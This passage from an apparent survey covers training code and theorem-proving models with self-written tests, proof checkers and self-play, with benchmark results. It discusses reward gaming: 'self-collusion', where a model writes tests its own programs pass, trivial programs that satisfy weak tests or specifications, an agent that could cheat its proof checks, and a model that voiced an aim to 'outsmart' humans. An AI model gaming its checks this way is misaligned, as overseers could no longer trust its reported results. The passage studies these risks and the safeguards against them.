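| 90 seconds should give 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | +1 |
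| 120 seconds should give 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| 3,781 seconds should give 61 | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
| 3,781 seconds should give 3 | fail | fail | pass | fail | −1 |

The third test, which is correct but useless, earns the same reward as the fourth, which is incorrect but harmless. Both rewards are below the average of 0.4, so after normalization both tests have a negative advantage and become less probable. If all the programs were right, every test would earn zero, so the verifier can learn only from problems on which the solver makes mistakes.

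A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that all the right programs pass, and 0 to the rest. The first three tests in the table would then get the same reward. The 120-second test is the easiest of the three to get right, so training would favour tests like it, which almost any program passes. Wang and colleagues tried this reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. After 100 training steps, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the model's correct tests, compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward. They also passed 14.7% of its incorrect tests, compared with 9.1%.

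### What CURE's training changed

Wang and colleagues trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model, on 4,500 of the easier problems in CodeContests, a collection of tasks from programming competitions. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the accuracy of a single program rose by 5.3 percentage points. Best-of-N accuracy, which here means writing 16 programs and keeping the one that passes most of 16 self-written tests, rose by 9.0 points. The accuracy of the tests rose by 37.8 points. The results for the larger model, in percent, were:

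| Benchmark | Accuracy of tests | Accuracy of one program | Best of 16 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 |
| MBPP | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 |
| CodeForces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |

Choosing among 16 programs by the model's own tests raised accuracy over a single program by an average of 9.4 points before training and 11.7 points after. In the self-training experiments described earlier, the benefit of checking instead shrank as the solver improved to the level of its own checks. CURE also trains the checks, using the supplied tests to identify good ones, so solving and checking can improve together. Better formatting explains little of the improvement, since even before training only 9% of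 the smaller model's tests and 1% of the larger one's were in an unreadable format.

The programs improved much less for Qwen3-4B, a model that already writes out long chains of reasoning, even though its test accuracy rose by 26 points on average. The accuracy of a single program rose by only 1.5 points and best-of-16 accuracy by 1.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a model already gets most of the benefit of extra checking from its own reasoning. Another possible reason is that it was trained for only 50 steps, compared with 350 for the other two models.

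The tests this small model wrote were still useful to other models. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, averaged 48.3% on the five benchmarks when its own tests were used to choose among 16 of its programs, and 53.8% when Qwen3-4B's tests were used. The 14-billion-parameter model improved about as much when Wang and colleagues trained it with these tests instead of the supplied ones. People may therefore need to supply tests only once, to train a good test writer.

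### Training without supplied tests

Sol-Ver uses no supplied tests or reference programs. Lin and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write 103,280 programming problems, and then programs and tests for them. The model worked out each test's expected output several times and used the most common answer. Programs and the tests they passed became examples to imitate. Programs that failed those tests became negative examples for writing programs, and the same test inputs with different expected outputs became negative examples for writing tests. A second stage of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), raised the probability of the good examples relative to the negative ones.

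After three rounds, the results were as follows, in percent:

| | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of programs | 38.6 → 41.0 | 18.2 → 27.2 |
| Accuracy of expected outputs | 42.7 → 51.8 | 20.1 → 41.5 |
| Wrong programs that pass the tests | 12.8 → 9.6 | 20.8 → 18.6 |

The paper's headline improvements, 19.63% for code and 17.49% for tests, are relative. The 17.49% matches the average fall in the last row, not the rise in test accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, programs had already reached 24.9% after the first stage of the first round. Part of that early jump may come from the model learning to format its answers, since Lin and colleagues found that its tests also followed the required format better as training went on.

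When Lin and colleagues used the same model's tests before training to choose among several programs on MBPP, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. Training on such tests still helped, probably because Sol-Ver can discard a problem, whereas choosing among programs means picking one for every problem. In the first round, only 45% of problems had a program that passed all its tests, and Sol-Ver discarded the rest.

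Lin and colleagues also tried relaxing this rule to accept the better program of a pair even if it had passed only some of the tests. This doubled the training data, from 12,525 to 25,525 examples, but accuracy on MBPP after the first round was 36.0%, compared with 40.8% under the strict rule, and was worse than the untrained model's. Requiring the better program to pass more than three quarters of the tests gave almost the same results as the strict rule.

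Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, apply reinforcement learning to the same problem. Their system also runs all the model's programs on all its tests, but it has no supplied tests to show which programs are right. Instead, it looks for a group of programs and tests that agree with each other, and rewards each program in the group with 1. A test earns a point if a program drawn from the group passes it. Since a test that always passes would earn this point too, the system also makes mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate changes, and gives a test a larger reward the more mutants fail it. The mutants serve the same purpose as the wrong programs in CURE.

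Training without labels raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code accuracy by 14.5% in relative terms. Fan and colleagues found that a fixed rule for picking the agreeing group became less reliable during training, because it was based on a certain level of skill in the solver and verifier, and their skill was changing. Adjusting the rule with ten labelled problems raised the gain to 21.6%, close to the result of training with known correct answers. A little outside evidence therefore helps a lot, at least on problems where the model's correct programs tend to agree.

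### Repairing a program over several turns

These systems use a test only to produce a score. A failed test also contains information about what went wrong, and *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to use that information. The model writes a program and some tests for it, an interpreter runs them, and the results go into the prompt for the next attempt. In training, the model gets up to three attempts, and the interpreter runs a test on the model's program only if a reference program passes that test first. After training there is no reference program, so the interpreter runs all the model's tests.

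ReVeal rewards a set of tests partly for the share that the reference program passes, which is close to the simple reward that made CURE's tests too easy. It also rewards them when the next version of the program passes more of the supplied tests than the last one did. Tests that pass everything don't earn this second reward because they give the model nothing to fix. The program earns no reward for passing the model's tests, because otherwise the model could gain by writing a trivial program that is easy to test.

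Jin and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 11,151 competition problems. On LiveCodeBench it solved 34.8% of problems at the first attempt and 38.7% after 25 turns, although it never had more than three turns in training. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without tests or repairs, solved 32.8%. On CodeContests, Jin's model solved 33.6% with 25 turns, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. The accuracy of the tests it wrote rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%.

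Jin and colleagues combined the trained model with the original one to find out which role was responsible. The table shows percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

| Writer of programs | Writer of tests | After 1 turn | After 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| Original | Trained | 29.0 | 33.8 |
| Trained | Original | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Trained | Trained | 34.8 | 37.7 |

After eight turns, training the program writer had raised the score by 4 to 5 points, and training the test writer had raised it by 1 to 2. Training the test writer also made revision less likely to break correct programs. With the trained program writer, revision broke 1.3% of correct programs when it used the original tests and none when it used tests from the trained test writer. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve with revision, scoring 33.4% at first and 33.0% after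 eight turns.

Rewarding good tests directly helped less than training in the loop. A version of ReVeal that rewarded only the final program reached 36.1% on LiveCodeBench after eight turns, compared with 37.7% for the full system. A version without the reward for test accuracy scored 38.0% on LiveCodeBench but 28.2% on CodeContests, where the full system scored 30.4%.

### One model or two

A model that writes both programs and tests could raise its reward by writing tests that its programs are sure to pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this self-collusion. They argue that preventing it requires a single model to write tests without seeing the program, which produces general tests that miss the program's particular mistakes. They therefore used two models with opposite goals. One gets more reward when its programs pass the tests, while the other reads each program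 and gets more reward when its tests make the program fail.

A test writer with this goal could earn reward by writing tests with impossible expected outputs. To prevent this, Code-A1 runs each test on a reference program and replaces any wrong expected output with the correct one. Half of the test writer's reward is for tests that were valid as written, and half is for difficulty. Rewarding only validity led to trivial tests, and rewarding only difficulty made training unstable. Code-A1 also keeps a record, called the Mistake Book, of tests that earlier programs failed, and includes them in later rounds so that old errors don't return.

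Both models started from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder and trained on 9,688 problems. The table shows the solver's average accuracy, in percent, on the HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench benchmarks.

| Parameters in each model | Before training | Trained on supplied tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
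| 7 billion | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1's two models scored higher than a single model at every size, but only by 0.3 to 1.5 points, with the smallest difference at 7 billion parameters. Code-A1 also trains twice as many weights. The single model scored close to a model trained on supplied tests.

Separating the roles did not help by itself. When Wang, Yan and colleagues hid the program from the test writer at the smallest model size, the average fell to 55.0%, below the single model's 55.9%. The advantage seems to come from letting the test writer read the program, and the purpose of the second model is to prevent collusion when it does. They did not test a single model that reads its own program, so their argument that it would collude remains untested.

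ReVeal shows that there are safeguards against collusion besides using a second model. Its single model sees its own program when it writes tests, yet the tests still became more accurate. Collusion would not increase the program's reward, because the supplied tests determine it. CURE has the same protection. The danger arises when a model's own tests determine the reward for its own programs, as in Sol-Ver and ZeroCoder. Both hide the program from the model when it writes the expected outputs, and ZeroCoder's mutants also reduce the reward for trivial tests.

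| System | What decides the program's reward | What makes a test good | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver | The model's own tests | One of the model's programs passes it and the rest of the set | Code snippets to inspire problems |
| ZeroCoder | Agreement among the model's programs and tests | An agreed program passes it and mutants fail it | Problems, and optionally ten labelled ones |
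| CURE | Supplied tests | Right programs pass it and wrong ones fail it | Problems and tests |
| ReVeal | Supplied tests | A reference program passes it and the next attempt improves | Problems, tests and reference programs |
| Code-A1 | The second model's tests, corrected by a reference program | It is valid and the program fails it | Problems and reference programs |

Code-A1's three-billion-parameter solver scored 66.2%, while CURE's seven-billion-parameter solver scored 64.3%. But Code-A1's solver started as a specialist coding model and CURE's did not, so the higher score is only weak evidence that Code-A1's method is better.

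### Why running the program helps

When a model writes both the program and the test, the interpreter still determines the result of running them, and convincing comments in the code cannot change it. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained models to predict such results without running the code. The models read a program and a new test, then predicted whether the tests would run successfully, whether they would now reach more lines of the program, and whether they would catch more planted errors. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.69. Running the tests gives all three answers directly, but takes more time and computing power.

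Wang and colleagues also show how little work a useful test can take. In their example, the task is to split a list of numbers into three consecutive parts so that the sum of the parts' first numbers is as small as possible. A correct program must do this for any list, but their model wrote a test using one short list, 2, 3, 4, 1, which can be split in only three ways. The sums are 9, 7 and 6, so the expected answer is 6. This simple test will still catch many faulty programs.

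Tests also give many results from little generated text, because each test can be run on every program. In CURE, 16 programs and 16 tests produce 256 results. A model judge would have to read and assess each program separately.

These advantages can make up for many mistakes in the tests. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) found that only 60% to 73% of model-written tests were correct on average, but correct programs still passed more of them than incorrect programs did. The paper attributes this to more than half of the tests being correct. Under the condition on $\mu$, however, half is not a special threshold. In Sol-Ver, the tests that Llama wrote before training did harm, which shows that running the code cannot make up for tests that are poor enough.

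### What tests miss

Tests cover a finite number of inputs, and a program that passes them can still fail on others. One of Code-A1's training problems asks for every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The solver's program passed all eight supplied tests but sometimes listed the same three numbers twice. The trained test writer exposed this error with the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of zero. Wilf and colleagues point out that passing a set of tests does not guarantee that a program meets its specification, whereas a sound formal verifier accepts only programs that do.

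Better inputs solve only part of the problem, because an input that triggers a fault reveals it only if the test's expected output is right. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) studied faulty programs from five language models. Model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults, even with inputs known to trigger them and an explicit description of the correct behaviour.

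A test's expected output is especially likely to be wrong when the model has already made the same mistake in the program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write ten programs for each task in three benchmarks. For each task they kept the faulty program that was hardest to catch, excluding any that failed more than half of the reference tests. Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty program. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

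This seems to contradict Code-A1, whose test writer did better when it could read the program. Reading faulty code can help a model choose an input that breaks it, but can also lead the model to copy the fault into the expected output. The results probably differ because Code-A1 uses a reference program to correct the expected outputs, which removes most of the copied faults, while the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues had no such correction.

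Hiding the program reduces this effect but doesn't make the tests independent, because the same weights still process the task description. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an earlier study of test writing in which language models' errors clustered tightly while human errors were widely spread. The model-written tests concentrated on the kinds of mistakes models make and neglected others. In Sol-Ver, when a program and its tests share a misreading of the task, training reinforces that misreading in both program writing and test writing.

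A vague task makes such agreement more likely, because the model has to guess what the user wants and may guess the same way twice. Wang and colleagues list ambiguous problems among the cases where their test-based ranking can fail. Haeri (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much clearer instructions help. He changed one line of the prompt to either include or leave out an instruction-by-instruction checklist of the specification's rules for the model writing the tests, which then guided repairs to the code. With the checklist, the resulting code was correct 38 percentage points more often for each of three Claude models, even though the prompt without it already asked for edge cases and invalid inputs. Doubling the number of tests without the checklist barely helped, and combining eight independent sets still gave much worse results than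 using the checklist.

Even with clear and correct tests, a program can earn a reward without doing the task. If every test expects the answer "True", a program that always returns "True" will pass. Lin and colleagues therefore chose tests with varied outputs.

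## Experiments with proof checkers: formal mathematics and verified programs

A proof checker is stricter than a set of tests because it accepts an answer only with a proof that covers every possible input.

### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A person or a model usually writes a proof by applying tactics, which are small programs that each move the argument forward, for example by splitting a goal into two simpler ones. The tactics build a "proof term", which contains the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that the term is valid. A bug in a tactic can produce a faulty proof term, but the kernel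 should reject it.

In the minutes task described earlier, a test might state that 3,781 seconds should give 63. A formal specification can instead require that for every whole number of seconds $s$, the program's answer $m$ satisfies

$$60m \le s < 60(m+1)$$

Dividing $s$ by 60 gives a whole number $m$ and a remainder between 0 and 59, so both inequalities hold. This proof covers every value of $s$ because it doesn't assume a particular one. No such proof exists for the faulty program that returns the minutes past the hour, because its answer breaks the second inequality whenever $s$ is 3,600 or more.

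Anyone relying on a checked proof still has to trust that the kernel is free of serious bugs, that the axioms are sound, and that the statement means what its writer intended, which Lean cannot check. Hubert and colleagues run each finished proof through Lean a second time, confirm that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and reject proofs containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

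### Self-play with verified programs

Wilf and colleagues used a checker of this kind for self-play in Propose, Solve, Verify (PSV). Each problem is a formal specification. The solver writes a Rust program and the hints needed to prove it correct, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. The checker, Verus, passes the resulting logical claims to a separate automatic solver. Verus is sound, meaning it accepts only programs that meet their specification, but it rejects some correct programs because it can't complete the proof.

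Each round has five steps:

1. The solver, a three-billion-parameter coding model, makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool.
2. Verus accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. Wilf and colleagues retrain the original model on one accepted solution per specification.
4. They label each specification by the share of attempts that Verus accepted: easy (at least 80%), medium (20% to 80%), hard (under 20%) or impossible (none).
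5. The proposer reads twelve labelled specifications, three of each kind, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty, which join the pool.

The proposer's weights never change, so it adapts only through the examples in its prompt. Wilf and colleagues trained the solver to imitate accepted programs instead of using GRPO, which would have made correct programs less probable whenever Verus failed to confirm them.

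The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt in three benchmarks. Dafny2Verus has 274 problems translated from another verification language. MBPP-Verified has 78 problems and HumanEval-Verified has 85, both adapted from well-known programming benchmarks. AlphaVerus, the previous best method, prompts a model with 50 examples and does not train it.

| Starting problems | Tested on | AlphaVerus | Training without new problems | PSV |
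|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | Dafny2Verus | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| Dafny2Verus | MBPP-Verified | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| Dafny2Verus | HumanEval-Verified | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| MBPP-Verified | MBPP-Verified | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval-Verified | HumanEval-Verified | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

The paper's headline figure, a 9.6-fold improvement, compares PSV's 36.8% with 3.8% for training without new problems. This comparison is flattering, because that baseline did worse than AlphaVerus on the same test. The solver had also practised on the test problems, although it never saw human solutions to them. The second and third rows are a better guide to general skill, because their test problems were new to the solver. In those rows, PSV solved 2.3 and 1.5 times as many problems as training without new ones.

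Wilf and colleagues then removed the check and trained on every solution, right or wrong. First-attempt accuracy fell from 65.6% to 31.8% on Dafny2Verus, from 25.3% to 11.3% on MBPP-Verified, and from 16.2% to 7.8% on HumanEval-Verified. Training without new problems gave similar or higher scores, so the invented problems helped only when Verus checked the solutions.

Changes to the proposer mattered less. Leaving out the difficulty labels lowered the scores by an average of 5.6% in relative terms. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, since Verus accepted 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard. Showing the proposer the same examples every time lowered the scores by 10.6%, because it repeated itself more. With fixed examples, 29% of its specifications were unique, compared with 45% when the examples changed.

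Raising the number of new specifications per round from 1,000 to 32,000 also increased accuracy on MBPP-Verified, from 22.3% to 44.3%. On Dafny2Verus, spreading 1,000 specifications over five rounds instead of one raised accuracy from 21.0% to 42.3%. Some of that gain may come from the solver retrying older problems in each round.

### Finding theorems within reach

Even with a perfect checker, a model learns nothing if every attempt fails. Dong and Ma (2025) ran into this problem when training a model to write proofs for Isabelle, another proof checker. At one stage, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at statements it had not yet proved were correct. In their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), a single model acts as both conjecturer, which proposes theorems, and prover, which tries to prove them. The conjecturer is trained to propose theorems that the prover can only just prove, so that the model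 has successes to learn from.

The conjecturer reads a theorem with its proof and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses, then writes a related statement. In one case the starting theorem was that $1+x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The conjecturer extended it to $1+x^n \le (1+x)^{2n}$ for every whole number $n \ge 1$.

The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in a human-derived dataset. Correct proofs become training data for the prover if fewer than half of the attempts at that statement succeeded. A conjecture becomes training data for the conjecturer if at least one attempt succeeded but no more than a quarter did, and the proof uses the lemma. With these rules, the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures during the Isabelle run.

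Dong and Ma's main experiment used Lean and ran for 48 rounds, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. The model proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a dataset of problems translated from ordinary language. The previous best result, from a system that trained without conjectures, was 13.2%. On miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, STP solved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem, while the same starting model solved 54.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

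The conjectures also improved results outside the dataset they were meant for. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model without the proofs of conjectures, its miniF2F score with 128 attempts fell from 61.2% to 58.3%. The full benefit is probably larger, because the retrained model still learned from LeanWorkbook proofs that STP might not have found without the conjectures.

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, started from about one million problems written by people, which a version of the Gemini language model translated into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, which guides a search through possible proofs much as AlphaZero's network guides its search through moves. The system randomly chooses whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, so a translation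 that turns out to be false can still provide useful practice.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also uses something like a proposer. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and the network trains on them before solving the original. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the undergraduate Putnam competition. A TPU is a Google AI chip.

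| Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants for 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants for 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants get. A separate system solved the geometry problem. The combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal and a record for AI at the time, though by 2026 AI systems were solving open research problems.

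Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, also adjusted the difficulty of problems to the system's skill, but without changing any weights. Their agent is a program that calls a fixed language model, runs Lean and decides what to try next. It improves by rewriting its own prompts, tools and procedure. In each of 15 generations, the researchers tested new versions of the agent on 76 problems, then replaced up to six that every agent in that generation had solved. They drew the replacements from a harder level once the best agent could solve 70% of the current one. All the problems came from a fixed pool, so the agent did not write its own.

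The first agent solved 12.7% of a separate set of 244 miniF2F problems. The best later agent from the run with changing problems solved 45.1%, compared with 32.0% for the best from the run that kept the same 76 problems. This is weak evidence for changing the problems, because Li and colleagues ran each version only once. They also tested nine agents from the run with changing problems and only two from the other, so that run had more chances of a high score. Results varied widely between agents, and one from the ninth generation solved just 11.9%, less than the first agent.

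The agents mostly evolved better ways to repair proofs. They wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages, looked up the correct lemma names and tried again. Some tried splitting a theorem into lemmas and proving these separately, but they often failed to combine them into a complete proof, and useful partial work received no credit. Goedel-Architect, whose designers built in this kind of decomposition by hand, has solved 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems using a different language model.

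An agent that can rewrite its own code might find a way to cheat, so Li and colleagues used a separate program, which the agent could not change, to check every proof against the original statement. The program rejected any proof that introduced a new theorem, since the agent could otherwise get credit for proving something easier.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

These safeguards ensure that a proof matches its statement, but the statement can be wrong. Suppose someone specifies a program for sorting a list of numbers but requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof is trivial, and the checker correctly accepts it. A single test would reveal the error, since sorting 3, 2, 2, 1 should give 1, 2, 2, 3.

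Adding conditions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the output must also have the same length as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. If every number in the output must also appear in the input, the program can turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The specification needs to require that each number appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. This is easy to overlook. When Wilf and colleagues illustrate Verus with a sorting function, they say only that its output must be sorted.

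Within PSV, a program that returns an empty list would be a correct answer to the incomplete specification, because the specification is the whole task. But if a person asks for a sorting program in ordinary language and a model has to write the specification, the model could misunderstand the request in the same way in both the specification and the program, as with the self-written tests described earlier. The proof would then be valid even though the program doesn't do what the user asked.

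Translating mathematics into Lean is hard even for specialists. AlphaProof's translator got 60% of a set of 50 IMO problems right on the first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Hubert and colleagues therefore had experts translate the 2024 IMO problems by hand, and their attempts at one problem failed throughout the first day. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because the system could try to prove or disprove any valid Lean statement. In the competition, a mistranslation could have led the system to prove a different problem.

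Benchmarks contain these errors too. Hubert and colleagues corrected miniF2F problems that were false or had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions are especially misleading because anything follows from them, so a model can prove the statement without doing the intended mathematics.

Dong and Ma examined 20 randomly chosen LeanWorkbook statements that STP had failed to prove, and found that 13 were unprovable. In one, Lean had parsed "xy" as a single variable instead of $x$ times $y$. Others left out an assumption, such as that the numbers are positive. From this sample, they estimated that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the dataset is provable. The 28.5% of statements that STP proved would then be between 42% and 74% of the provable ones.

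A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than an unprovable one, because a prover can earn a reward for a valid proof of it without solving the intended problem. An unprovable statement only wastes computation. One partial remedy is to have a prover show that two versions of a statement are equivalent. Hubert and colleagues used AlphaProof this way to improve their translator, but the method required a correct Lean version of each problem for comparison.

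### Which theorems are worth proving

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not the theorem is important, so a proposer needs another way to judge which theorems are worth proving. STP relies mainly on how often the prover succeeds, which measures difficulty but not interest. One of its conjectures was that dividing $x^n-1$ by $x-1$ leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma note that such an odd statement is unlikely to appear in any dataset, though they think it might help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

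Dong and Ma added two safeguards against poor conjectures. The first discards the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of their statements, since a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. The second is meant to keep the conjectures varied. In early experiments, the model wrote mostly about algebraic manipulation, even when it started from number theory, so they gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved statements in the dataset. STP writes its own theorems, but their topics still depend partly on problems that people chose.

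Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, explain mathematically how a system can prove more and more theorems without learning much. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover of the kind they consider would have nearly the same chance of proving either. They prove that if at least a fixed fraction of the links from any finite group of theorems lead outside the group, a conjecturer taking random steps through the network can make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially with the number of rounds. But many of these theorems may be closely related, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic problems.

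Chen and Li suggest also counting the theorems within a few steps of those the prover already has. In their illustration, two provers each have six theorems. The first prover's theorems all come from one cluster, while the second's come from two, so the second has more new theorems within reach. Chen and Li propose an algorithm that chooses conjectures to increase the number within reach. It could make a system's collection of theorems more varied, but a theorem can be very different from all the known ones and still interest no one.

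Hubert and colleagues point out that AlphaProof's competition problems all use a fixed library of known concepts. Research mathematicians also invent new concepts and have to judge which ones are worth developing. Hubert and colleagues say that how to give an AI system this kind of mathematical taste is "a fascinating open research question".

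## Experiments in which the model also writes the problems

A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the solver improves, because with GRPO the solver learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled answers are right. With 16 sampled answers, this almost never happens if each has a 50% chance of being right, but it happens 19% of the time at 90% and 85% of the time at 99%. Problems far beyond the solver's ability don't help either. People can write harder problems, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as the solver improved. The alternative is to train a proposer to write problems that suit the solver's current ability.

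### Rewarding the proposer for difficulty

Absolute Zero, the system built by Zhao and colleagues, uses the proposer's reward introduced earlier. If $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts at a problem that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the solver never solves or always solves earns 0. One that it solves 25% of the time earns 0.75, and one that it solves 75% of the time earns 0.25.

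Under this rule, the proposer gets little reward on average for problems that are almost impossible. The reward approaches 1 as success becomes rarer, but it is zero if every attempt fails, as usually happens with such problems. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this is only 0.07 when $p$ is 1%, and it peaks at 0.65 when $p$ is about 26%. With 64 attempts, it peaks when $p$ is about 6%, so more attempts favour harder problems.

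### Three exercises from one program

Every problem in Absolute Zero involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. With a program that converts seconds to whole minutes, as in the earlier example, the three types of exercise would be:

- Deduction: given the program and the input 3,781, predict the output. The interpreter compares the solver's answer with the true output, 63.
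- Abduction: given the program and the output 63, find an input that produces it. Any whole number from 3,780 to 3,839 is right, so the interpreter runs the program on the solver's number and checks the result.
- Induction: given several inputs with their outputs and a short message about the program, write the program. The interpreter tests it on further pairs that the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers will fail.

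For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a message. Python then runs the program to get the outputs. The proposer never has to state the right answer, so it can misunderstand its own program without putting an error in the answer key.

Python also checks whether a problem is fit to use. The program must run without an error and return something, and it must not use certain software packages that could harm the computer. It must also give the same output when run twice, because a program whose output depends on chance has no single right answer. The proposer loses a point if a proposal fails these checks.

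Zhao and colleagues started with a single program that returns its input unchanged. From then on, they showed the proposer some of the system's earlier problems and asked it to write something different.

### Gains from code to mathematics

After practising only on programs, Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 10.9 points higher on six mathematics benchmarks, and the coding version of the same model scored 15.2 points higher. Larger coding models gained more overall. The table shows percentage scores before and after training. The combined score is the mean of the programming and mathematics scores, and the last column gives its rise in points.

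| Parameters in the coding model | Programming | Mathematics | Combined | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |

Almost all of the extra gain in larger models came from mathematics. Some of it was probably ability the models already had but didn't show before training, since the 14-billion-parameter model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter one. Results for the general-purpose 7B model also support this explanation. Absolute Zero raised its combined score from 39.8% to 46.8%, while the standard instruction-tuned version, which learned from conventional training data, scores 46.7%. Reaching that level without human-written problems is an achievement, but it doesn't show that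 self-play took the model beyond what ordinary training can do.

Zhao and colleagues compare their mathematics gains with an average gain of 0.65 points for other models trained on programming problems that people had selected. Most of those models had less to gain because they started from the instruction-tuned version. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2. Training directly on human-written mathematics problems led to higher mathematics scores, with one such model reaching 45.8%. It also worked better for Llama 3.1 8B, whose combined score rose by 4.5 points with human-written problems and 3.2 with Absolute Zero.

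Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to work from its prompt, the general-purpose model scored 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for the full system. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8%, and using only deduction exercises lowered it to 43.3%. Varied problems seem to have mattered more than a well-trained proposer.

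The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning during training, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that chooses its own training problems still needs human oversight.

### A vote in place of the interpreter

A Python interpreter cannot mark a mathematics question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a vote instead. They made two copies of one base model, trained one as proposer and the other as solver, and alternated between them:

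1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. If $a$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns $1-2\,|a-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 when five of the ten answers match, 0.6 when three or seven do, and 0 when all ten do.
3. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven answers match.
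4. The solver trains on these questions, with the most common answer as a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct because the samples agree on it.

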